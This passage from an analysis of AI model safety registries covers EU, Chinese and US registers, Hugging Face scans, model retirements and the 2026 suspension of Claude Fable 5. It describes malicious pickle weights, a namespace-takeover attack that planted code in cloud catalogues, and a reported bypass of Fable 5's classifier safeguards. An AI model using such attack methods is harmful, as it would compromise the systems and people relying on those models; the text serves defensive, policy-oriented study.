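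A provider could reasonably argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and so there is nothing to register, because the amendments postponed the section of the EU AI Act that defines the category. The counterargument is that the EU rewrote the timetable in detail but left the registration article unchanged. The dispute matters little to a hospital for now, because the database hasn't opened. Providers can't file entries, so any search would come back empty.

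The ban could also take effect before the database opens. If the Commission opened the database on the last day of 2027, it would still have met the expected date, but paragraph 8 would already have applied for four weeks, during which no public authority could find an entry for any system. The EU would presumably issue guidance or another delay before letting that happen.

Systems already on the market will leave a longer gap in the register. The Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the rules take effect, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. A provider that sells the same triage tool to a private clinic in November 2027 and never changes it much might never have to register it. If the provider intended the tool for state hospitals, it would have until August 2030, 32 months after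 the ban begins. During those months, a system may be missing from the register only because it was on the market before the rules took effect.

### The list of the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The general threshold in the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose is ten times as high.

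A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no specific deadline for adding a model to the list.

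An entry on this list establishes only that a model is powerful enough for the stricter rules. That helps determine the developer's obligations to the regulator, but it is little guide to whether the model is suitable for writing discharge summaries. A hospital could easily misread the list as a block-list or an allow-list. It would then either refuse the models under the closest supervision while accepting smaller ones that nobody had examined, or mistake size for safety.

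Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026, and the July amendments to the law did not change the article. The article sets no deadline for telling users and creates no public status field that would show a recall.

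If a hosted model were recalled, the host would stop serving it, and a hospital using it would see an error message before most registries could notify it. Recalling a downloadable model is harder because the hospital's copy would keep working as before, so the hospital would depend on someone telling it about the recall.

The amendments are stricter for AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, for example when one company makes both the system and the model inside it. The office must publish its decisions on whether such a company broke the law, including the company's name and the main content of the decision. It must also issue a decision to close the case if it finds no grounds for one against the company. A relying party could therefore tell a system that the office had investigated and cleared from one it had never looked at, at least for the matter in the case.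 But the office publishes only at the end of the process, and when a national authority asks it to step in, it has up to four months to reply whether it will.

### Reports that go to the regulator

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary set of commitments that helps developers show they comply with the Act, provides for more detailed and more recent information. The developer of a model with systemic risk writes a model report, which sets out the risks and why the developer considers them acceptable. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines that reasoning, it must finish updating the report before it offers the changed version. The AI Office then gets access to the updated report within five business days. The six-monthly update is a backstop for a developer's most capable models.

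This rule keeps information current much better than the database's "up to date" requirement, because the new assessment has to come before the new version. In the triage example, a similar rule would prevent anyone from rerouting the tool to another model until the paperwork described that model. However, a hospital gets little direct benefit, because developers must give the full report to the AI Office but have to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

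The code also covers model documentation, a technical description for companies building on the model. *Global AI Governance Overview* reports that developers must provide current documentation within 14 days of a request from one of these companies and keep earlier versions for ten years. They may publish all, part or none of it. Under the paper's definition, a company that only puts an interface on a model isn't building on it. The hospital, which only uses the model, would have to rely on its software supplier to request the documentation, and a supplier that only adds an interface might have no right to it either.

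| Record | Who can see it | How soon it must change |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the EU database | Anyone, once it opens | "Up to date", with no number of days |
| Its section for police and borders | The Commission and certain national authorities | The same |
| List of models with systemic risk | Anyone | "Up to date", with no number of days |
| Full model report | The AI Office | Before a deliberate change that undermines it reaches the market; access within five business days |
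| Model documentation | The AI Office and companies building on the model, on request | Kept current; 14 days to answer those companies |

These registers are unhelpful for relying parties because the records with firm deadlines are mostly closed to them and the public records have no such deadlines. The Commission could improve this with little effort by showing, next to each public entry, the date the provider last confirmed it.

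### China: a filing with a test behind it

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. A hospital that uses a model only among its own staff, for example as a drafting tool, generally falls outside the measures and doesn't have to file.

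The assessment has a pass mark, which the EU database lacks. A technical standard from 2024 describes 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. The provider, or an outside firm it hires, prepares at least 2,000 test questions. In a manual check, testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Testers also check whether the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and whether it answers harmless ones.

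These tests are too narrow to show that a model is safe for patients. The 31 risks include inaccurate answers, and the standard identifies medical information as a service that needs more care. But if a model passed a broad bank of questions, a hospital would still know very little about how often the model leaves out a drug allergy.

The regulator began publishing a list of filed services in April 2024, with 117 entries. The list gave each model's name, the company and its province, a filing number and a date. The total reached 302 by the end of 2024 and 346 by 31 March 2025. The regulator was then adding a service every two days, so the current total must be far higher. Apps that call a model someone else has filed go through a simpler registration with the provincial office.

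An app must display the name of the filed model it uses and the filing number, either prominently or on its product page. Users can then look up the filing on the public list. However, the number identifies only a filing, and the published name often covers a whole family of models, so the number doesn't prove that the version currently in use is the one that was assessed. The number also isn't automatically removed from an app's page if the filing ends.

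China's rules on changes are more exact than the EU's. Under the algorithm filing rules, which the 2023 measures apply to these services, a provider must update its filing within ten working days of a change and cancel it within 20 working days of closing the service. A relying party can therefore calculate how late a provider that follows the rules might be. The cancellation could come about four weeks after a service closes, or later if there is a public holiday.

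App stores do much of the enforcement. Shortly before the measures took effect in 2023, Apple removed around 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such apps needed a permit. Since September 2025, stores have also had to ask during review whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check how it labels that content. A store can stop new downloads the same day, which reaches most users faster than a list they would have to look up. Removing an app has less effect on companies that connect to the model directly.

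Removals are harder to follow than additions. The regulator's notices report new filings and running totals. When it announced the results of a campaign against misuse of AI in June 2025, it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and mini-programs, but did not publish a complete list of names. A user who found a service in an old notice would have to check whether a later decision had superseded it, which can't be determined from a total.

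### New York and California

The two US state registers record people and companies, so neither can include a judgment of a model's safety. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developer registration starting in November 2026, according to WXXI News (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A hospital can learn from an entry that a developer has registered with the state. The entry would be the same for all of that developer's models, even if their safeguards are very different, as they are for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

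The version of California's AB 1405 before the legislature in 2025 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. The hospital could then check whether the firm behind a test report in its record's evidence field had enrolled. Enrollment wouldn't show that the audit was good or which version of the model the firm had tested.

### What a missing entry means

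| Register | What an entry establishes | What absence may mean |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | The provider has described its system and declared that it complies | The database hasn't opened, the use isn't on the list, the system is older than the rules, the entry is restricted or national, or the provider broke the law |
| EU list of models with systemic risk | The model falls under the stricter rules | The model is less capable, or the Commission hasn't listed it yet |
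| China's filing list | The service went through a security assessment and the regulator accepted the filing | The service isn't for the public, an app relies on another company's filing, the filing is pending or over, or the provider broke the law |
| New York's register | The developer has registered | The law doesn't cover the developer, or the developer hasn't complied |
| California's registry | An auditor has enrolled | Nothing about any model |

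Of these registers, only the EU database carries an express ban on using a system that is missing from it, and the ban applies only to public authorities. In China the service must file, and the requirement affects users mostly through the app store. This difference affects how a hospital should program its lookup. Software that blocked every tool without an entry would correctly stop an unregistered triage tool in a state hospital in 2031, but it would also wrongly stop a discharge-summary tool there, which never needed an entry.

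The software therefore has to determine whether an entry should exist before it can interpret a missing one. That depends on the product's intended use, who runs the hospital, when the product first went on sale and how much its design has changed since. The hospital knows the first two but has to ask the provider, whose registration it is trying to check, about the others.

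## Model hubs and cloud catalogues: scan results, retirement dates and local approval

Model hubs and cloud services already publish machine-readable information about individual models, though none of it is a safety status. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, reports whether scanners have found malicious code in a model's files. Cloud companies announce when they will stop serving a model. An organization that runs downloaded models can keep its own list of approved files, but the list won't reflect a suspension announced elsewhere unless someone tells the organization.

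### What the scans look for

A model on Hugging Face is a repository, a folder that holds the weights, the settings and sometimes code, with a recorded history of changes. Any file in the folder could contain a virus, but weights saved in the pickle format carry an extra risk. A pickle file can include instructions that the computer runs when a program loads the file, so an attacker can hide a malicious program inside what looks like a set of numbers. Pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*.

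Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone changes the repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. For pickle files, it also lists the outside functions that the file would call. There is little reason for a model file to call a function that runs system commands, for example.

Security companies add their own scans. Protect AI's scanner looks for attacks through pickle and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Hugging Face explains that JFrog designed its scanner to raise fewer false alarms, because code inside a weights file isn't always malicious. VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyzes suspicious files, has begun working with Hugging Face on threats to AI models.

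A clean result means only that the scanners found no malicious code they could recognize. Model K could leave the drug allergies out of every discharge summary and still pass every scan, because its files would contain only ordinary numbers. Hugging Face's software interface would still mark such a file "safe", which a hospital's programmer could easily misread as meaning that the model itself is safe.

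The scans can miss malicious code too. Protect AI, which sells its own scanner, quotes a warning in Hugging Face's documentation that the hub's pickle check is "not 100% foolproof" and that users remain responsible for what they download.

### How a missing scan appears

On the website, a scanned file has a badge that reads "ok" or "infected". If a file has neither badge, its scan may be waiting to start, still running, or stopped by an error. A scan takes up to a few minutes, so a hospital that sees neither badge should wait and check again. If there is still no badge after an hour, the scan has probably failed, and waiting longer may not help.

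By default, the Python library that many programs use to reach Hugging Face doesn't fetch scan results. The security field then contains "None" for every file, including files that Hugging Face has marked unsafe. Programmers have to turn on an optional setting to get the results, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. Requests with this setting take the server more work, so each page of results covers 50 files instead of 1,000.

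| What the user or software finds | What it means |
|---|---|
| "Ok" badge, or "safe: True" | The scan found no malicious code it could recognize |
| "Infected" badge | The scan found something suspicious |
| No badge | The scan is waiting, running or has failed |
| "None" when the software didn't ask for results | Nothing about the file |

People who download models with a command may never see the website's warnings. In a 2025 forum thread, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user who downloaded models this way asked how to see the results before fetching a malicious file. The answer was the optional setting. This may partly explain why the security firm Trail of Bits wrote in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people who download models have "little to no protection" against malicious files, even though Hugging Face scans them all. Trail of Bits was introducing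 its own scanner at the time.

A program that reads the scan results still needs a rule for handling unfamiliar ones. Hugging Face's *Interface*, a reference for its JavaScript library, describes a file's security status as plain text and gives no fixed list of values. Software that blocks only files marked "unsafe" would let through a file marked "pending" or "error". Some download tools read a result for the whole repository. This result has one field for whether there are unsafe files and another for whether the scans have finished. A tool that reads only the first field would treat an unfinished scan as a clean one.

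Toolmakers have chosen different defaults. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example policy that rejects any model Hugging Face hasn't marked "SAFE", including models with no scan result. LocalAI, which runs models on a user's own computers, checks for unsafe files before a download, but the check is labelled "best-effort" in its settings and users can switch it off.

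### How old is a clean scan?

The library's example of a scan result gives the date the file last changed but not the date it was scanned. The scan date matters because scanners are updated to detect new attacks. In March 2025, Hugging Face said that it scanned files when they changed and when someone visited the repository's page. By July 2026, it had removed the part about visits from its documentation. If it also stopped scanning on visits, a file unchanged since 2024 may have a clean result from 2024, when the scanner could detect fewer attacks.

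Protect AI publishes the dates of its own scans. Its page *mishig / testdocs*, on one small test repository, lists seven versions. Four show the date of their latest scan, in October or November 2024, and the other three are marked "Never scanned". A hospital could use these dates to enforce a maximum age for scans. It could also see from the page that a scan of one version doesn't cover the next.

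Hugging Face advises the owner of a suspicious file to delete it, after which the repository appears safe again. But the repository keeps its earlier versions unless the owner also rewrites its history, so a hospital whose software fetches a particular earlier version could still receive the suspicious file.

### When someone else takes over a name

A program usually requests a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, made up of the account that published the model and the model's title. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an owner deleted an account, Hugging Face made the account's name available again. Anyone could then register it and publish a different model under the same full name.

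Suppose a company called NorthClinic publishes a model, Letters, and a hospital's software downloads "NorthClinic/Letters" whenever it starts. If NorthClinic deletes its account, the software gets an error, and somebody at the hospital will probably look into it. If a stranger then registers "NorthClinic" and uploads another model called Letters, the error disappears and the software loads the stranger's files.

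A change of ownership can hide the problem. If another company buys NorthClinic and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the hospital notices nothing. The buyer may then delete the old account. If a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops working and the hospital receives the stranger's version without seeing an error at any point.

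Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues, both of which offered models from Hugging Face. In each catalogue they found models whose owners had deleted their accounts. They registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing their own code and deployed it through the catalogue. In both cases the code gave them access to the environment where the model ran, and they then removed the code from the repository. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names a stranger could claim.

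Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, but the researchers gave concrete demonstrations and reported the problem to all three companies. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose owner has disappeared. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can't deploy them. A daily scan could still miss a quick takeover. If an owner deletes an account at nine in the morning and a stranger registers the name at noon, a midnight scan that checks only whether the account exists would find the stranger's account and leave the model unmarked.

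If a safety registry approved models by name, a stranger who took over a model's name would also take over its approval. The registry would still list "NorthClinic/Letters" as approved after the takeover, so even a hospital that checked it every hour would get the wrong answer.

### Hashes and signatures

Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a model by exact version as well as by name. Each saved change to a repository has an identifier, and a program can request the files as they stood at that change. If a stranger has taken over the name, the new repository won't contain the old change. Hugging Face's library then reports that it can't find that version, so the hospital's software stops instead of loading the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano also suggest that organizations with sensitive uses keep their own copy of a model after checking it, which also protects them from outages.

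A hash lets the hospital check a copy wherever it came from. Hugging Face publishes hashes for large files, including weights, but the hospital has to get the expected hash from the registry's record. If a stranger controls the repository and uploads a different file, the hash on Hugging Face will match that file.

The weights are only part of a model, however. Hugging Face's example listing of one repository also includes a settings file and the vocabulary the model uses to split text into pieces. Editing either file could change how the model behaves without changing the hash of the weights. A registry would therefore do better to record a hash for every file, or the identifier of the repository version, which covers them all.

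A digital signature, made with the publisher's private key, also shows who vouches for the file. According to NVIDIA, its model catalogue displays a "Signed" badge on signed models, and its command-line tool has a "Has Signed Version" column that software can read. The column's name suggests that "True" means at least one version is signed, so it is safer for software to also check the version it is about to use.

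A signature would have protected the hospital from the stranger, who lacks NorthClinic's private key, but not from a faulty model that NorthClinic had signed itself. The hospital would also need a recent status record to learn that NorthClinic had withdrawn the file, as with a web certificate.

Anyone may download open weights, and their safeguards can be removed, so a safety status for the original model doesn't carry over to a modified copy.

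### Retirement dates in the cloud

A hospital that uses a hosted model has no file to hash, but the host usually tells it how long the model will be available. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Google Cloud publishes each model's lifecycle stage and retirement date, along with advice on what to use next. Anthropic also publishes retirement dates.

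Users can infer little about a model's safety from a "retired" label, because a company may retire an old model just to free up computers for a new one. A retirement date, like the expiry date of a web certificate, doesn't help users anticipate an unplanned change, such as the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5.

Siddiqui collected 22 model retirements at three companies. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, with a range of 4 to 40. Seventeen of the 22 models lasted less than two years. Ku and Siddiqui caution that the list doesn't include every retirement, and that a model's release date may not be the first day it was available on every service. Even if 16 months is a rough figure, a yearly audit would examine a typical model only once or twice before it was retired.

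The end date can also depend on the host. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on its own services on 19 February 2026, but Google Cloud had later shutdown dates for both. On 20 February, a record listing Claude Sonnet 3.7 as "retired" would have been wrong for a hospital that bought it through Google. This is another reason to include the host in the model identifier.

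Published retirement dates also change. In April 2026 Google gave 16 October as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on its cloud service, but by late August its table listed 20 October. A hospital relying on the April date would have switched four days early, which does no harm. If Google had brought the date forward, a hospital with an old copy of the table could have lost its drafting tool without warning. Stored retirement dates therefore need a maximum age, as safety records do.

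Retirement also makes it harder to investigate past decisions. EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years, about seven times the median lifespan in Siddiqui's list. It doesn't require them to keep the model running. Suppose a patient complains in 2029 about a triage decision from 2026. The regulator might have the provider's full paperwork but no way to test what the model would have decided for a patient of a different age. The weights may still exist, but an outside reviewer might not be able to use them.

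### What changes with a replacement model

When a host retires a model it often recommends a replacement, which may behave differently. Ku and Siddiqui have some evidence of this from Groq, a company that runs open models for its customers. Groq recommended replacing Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Siddiqui had already given both models the same 50 cases to approve or decline. Each model saw every case three times, and its most frequent answer counted as its decision.

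The two models reached opposite decisions in 19 of the 50 cases, or 38%. Llama, the older model, approved 23 cases, while GPT-OSS, its replacement, approved only 6. In 18 of the 19 disagreements, Llama approved the case and GPT-OSS declined it. With only 50 cases, the true rate of disagreement is uncertain (95% confidence interval 26% to 52%).

Ku and Siddiqui acknowledge that the study has important weaknesses. Siddiqui hadn't designed the experiment to test replacements, and Ku paired up the existing answers only after seeing Groq's recommendations. Llama could write at most 120 tokens, whereas GPT-OSS could write 900 and was instructed to use a low level of reasoning. These different settings may explain some of the reversals. The comparison also shows only that the models often disagreed, not which one was right.

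Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-OSS 20B, a second recommended change, reversed 32 of the 50 decisions. Ku and Siddiqui give this result less weight because the older model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so almost any stricter model would often have disagreed with it. Chance variation explains little of either result. When Siddiqui repeated the cases on the same model, the decision changed in only 2 of every 100 combinations of model and case.

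Given these findings, a registry shouldn't transfer an approval from a retired model to the host's recommended replacement unless someone has tested the replacement for the same use. It also shouldn't approve a whole model family at once, because GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI released on the same day, differed in 15 of the 50 cases.

Based on the same data, a hospital might be able to detect a host changing a model without notice by sending it 20 fixed approve-or-decline cases every morning and comparing the decisions with the previous day's. If the hospital's cases were about as sensitive as Siddiqui's, a change like the one from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-OSS 120B would reverse about eight decisions, while an unchanged model would usually reverse none. Comparing the exact wording of the answers would work badly, because the two Llama models changed the wording of their reasons in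 40 of 100 combinations even though the models themselves had stayed the same.

### A local list of trusted files

A hospital that runs downloaded models can avoid many of these problems by approving each file itself. SecAI-Hub's *ai-model-registry*, a small open-source program, keeps a list of approved files on an organization's own computers. The list covers models, tokenizers (files that split text into pieces) and adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves). It identifies each file by its hash, so if someone takes over a model's name and substitutes a different file, that file won't match the approved one.

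Every file on the list has one of five states: acquired, quarantined, trusted, revoked or deleted. Only a trusted file may run, and a file becomes trusted only after it passes the checks that the organization's policy requires. If someone copies a new model onto the hospital's server without these checks, the model can't run. When staff revoke a file, the program blocks it but keeps its history, so an investigator can later find out when the hospital trusted it.

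A companion program, *ai quarantine*, checks the file in seven stages and rejects it if any stage fails. Its recommended production settings require behavior tests as well as scans, so they go further than Hugging Face's search for malicious code. The program also rejects the file if a scanner is missing, whereas a tool with a best-effort check might continue. These descriptions come from the project itself. Passing its behavior tests wouldn't show that a model was suitable for discharge summaries unless the tests covered that use.

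The registry's main weakness is that the software won't fetch news of a problem by itself. The recommended settings for the checking program allow no outgoing network connections, and SecAI OS, an operating system from the same project, blocks outgoing traffic by default, with a few exceptions. The same isolation helps keep patients' notes inside the hospital.

Suppose the hospital runs Model K on its own server and marks it as trusted on 2 November 2026. On 24 November the national agency suspends its approval because of the missing drug allergies. The file on the server hasn't changed, so its hash still matches and the registry still lists it as trusted. The registry is working as intended, since it records only that the hospital approved this exact file. A staff member has to hear about the suspension and change the state to "revoked". If the person responsible is on leave until 8 December,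 the model could keep drafting letters for two weeks.

None of the five states means "out of date", so a trusted file has no built-in date for a recheck. The hospital could add a daily check by importing a signed list of suspended models every morning, over a single permitted connection or on a memory stick. Its software would compare the list with the hashes of its trusted files and revoke any that matched. The list would need a maximum age, in case a delivery failed.

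A list of suspended hashes would be easy to evade on its own, because changing a single number in the weights produces a new hash that isn't on the list. The local registry prevents this by blocking any file the hospital hasn't approved, including the altered copy.

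## The 2026 US restrictions on Anthropic and its models

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two AI models for every customer, three days after releasing them. They stayed off for more than two weeks. This is probably the closest real case to a safety registry suspending a model, but customers had no official register to consult and found out from Anthropic's website, cloud hosts or error messages. Changes in whether the law allowed access, whether anyone had shown the safeguards to be inadequate, and whether the service was running came on different days. The Defense Department had earlier labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the search that federal contractors must run every three months probably wouldn't have revealed that.

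### Three days on sale

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale, and developers could call it as claude-fable-5. Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

Much of Fable 5's protection comes from classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic informs the user. In early use this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It could have happened more often in a hospital, because Anthropic had set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 might therefore have written some discharge summaries on an ordinary day, and a record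 that approved only Fable 5 would not have covered them.

### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", he wrote, the company needed a license to export either model or release it to any "foreign person", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That term included foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff.

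The order didn't forbid American citizens to use the models. But Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it. This is plausible, but Transformer cites no document that proves it.

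Gold reports in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* that Anthropic initially had 90 minutes to pull the models, citing what a source close to the company told CNN. The shutdown took longer. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps at 9:01 p.m. His script, which sent the model a greeting about once a minute, got its last reply at 9:57 and its first error at 9:59.

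By then Anthropic's status page had announced the suspension. Pulsetic's copy of that page, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), dates the announcement to 12:50 a.m. on 13 June, as does the monitoring service IsDown. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) gives 1:26 a.m. for a similar notice from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. None of the copies gives a time zone, but they probably use Coordinated Universal Time, four hours ahead of Eastern Time. The reseller APIYI had mentioned the AWS pause by 10:25 p.m. Eastern, in *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026), so AWS must have announced it before then.

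| Eastern Time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 6:51 p.m. | The reported 90 minutes run out, if they began on receipt |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's script gets its first error |
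| 10:25 p.m. | APIYI announces that it has paused its own service |

Willison's access therefore lasted 69 minutes after the status page had listed it as suspended. A registry that copied the page would have recorded the suspension too early, which is an unusual error for a status record. Customers who watched the page had about an hour's warning, while others could have had none before their requests started to fail.

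Anthropic offers email and text alerts about such incidents, so a hospital didn't need someone to watch the page all evening. But the entry's severity was "minor", and its only text was a link to the company's statement. Hospital software that ignored minor incidents would have missed the complete loss of the model.

Some customers used Fable 5 through GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. GitHub (2026) suspended the model there the same day, "following Anthropic's announcement", and told customers in a note added to the post announcing the model's launch.

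### What the customers' software received

Willison's script received error 404, the standard code for "not found", along with a message that Fable 5 was not available, a suggestion to use Opus 4.8 and a link to Anthropic's statement. A person could understand the message, but software that read only the code couldn't tell a suspended model from a misspelled name.

APIYI's customers, who used the model through Amazon's Bedrock service, got error 500, which means an unspecified internal fault. The message ended with a suggestion to try again, and software that kept doing so would have been retrying for more than two weeks.

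The error may not have come from the suspension. In *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the Japanese IT company Classmethod tried several routes to the model on 1 July, after its return. One route worked. Another returned the same error 500 on all three attempts, and a third returned error 404 in all five regions tested, with a message that the model "does not exist". Customers could therefore get either code whether the model was suspended or available, so a relying party needs the reason for a refusal in a separate field that software can read.

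Automatically following the suggestion to use Opus 4.8 would also be risky, because the hospital's approval might not cover that model. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to list every process that depends on one model's name and to test replacements before they need them. Forrester thinks the suspension did little damage to large companies, mainly because few had built anything important on Fable 5 in three days. The same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would probably have been far more disruptive.

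### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026), and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the part of the department that assesses models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it was hard to call a bypass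 that unlocked a "cyber weapon" anything but serious.

An unnamed official gave Axios another reason, which Transformer quotes: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could repair a safeguard but could do little about the government's defenses, so if this was the real reason, no test of the model would have been enough to lift the restrictions.

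Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing special, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities in its tests. All eight models it named, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also reproduce the code. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the bypass let through only requests of that kind. Outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

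Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It had also reported in its launch announcement that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models shows what attackers gained from this bypass, but not whether someone would soon find a better one. Anthropic did have some outside support from Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who said he had seen the research. He found "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that could justify the reaction.

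The government's letter to Anthropic contained no details, and up to that evening the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Judging by what has since become public, the reported bypass probably gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, though the government may have had other evidence. An honest record in mid-June would have read "bypass reported, severity disputed" and named both parties. Changing the safety field to "unsafe" or leaving it unchanged would have meant taking a side in the dispute.

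The lack of an agreed industry scale for jailbreak severity is part of the difficulty. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how far they go beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they leave to the attacker, and how easily someone could find the method. A registry could publish each score with its date and the name of whoever gave it. Developers would need to let someone else do the scoring, because otherwise the June argument would continue as a dispute over the scores.

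### An order that outsiders couldn't look up

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the export control bureau tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Reuters had described a copy a day earlier. Until then, the public mostly had Anthropic's own summary of the order against it. A hospital could not have checked the terms, and a registry would have had no official text to copy unless the government supplied one. Forrester adds that the law might prevent a supplier from warning its customers.

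It was also unclear whether the order was lawful. The Commerce Department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although users receive the model's answers but not its weights. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's export control bureau had said that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review calls the new reading "a considerable stretch", but suggests the department could argue that access gives away some of the technology because foreign companies can train a copy of a model on its answers.

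One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. A registry would have needed an entry for the order before the court ruled, and "in force, under challenge" would have been correct whichever side was right about the law.

Nobody outside the talks could tell when access might return. Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials almost daily, and on 17 June Trump said negotiations were "going fine". The next day four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access, who would decide and how long it would take (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted an answer by 26 June.

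A status record could still have had a "next update" during these two weeks. The registry could have promised to confirm each day whether the order was still in force, without predicting when the talks would end.

### A return in stages

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first. This order is odd if a model's status describes its safety, but makes sense if the government cared mainly about who had access.

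Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the organizations on it as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, DW described them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms, and *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described them as government organizations. An infrastructure company could not have worked out from these accounts whether it had permission. Organizations on the list also had to wait for Anthropic to set up their access.

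Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June and posted the wording on X, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The public post made the end of the order much easier to verify than its beginning. Anthropic announced the same day that it would start restoring access on 1 July, as Willison recorded.

Fable 5 returned at different times on different hosts. Anthropic promised it on its own services for 1 July and on the big cloud services "as quickly as possible". Classmethod got an answer from the model through Bedrock at 2:50 a.m. Eastern that morning. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot later that day, in a post that TraeAI (2026) copied.

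According to DW, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Such a promise can be a good reason to end an export control. But lifting the restrictions was not an approval of Fable 5, and a hospital can't learn from it how the model performs on its patients' notes.

### Three facts in one field

A record with a single status field would have misled somebody on most of these days.

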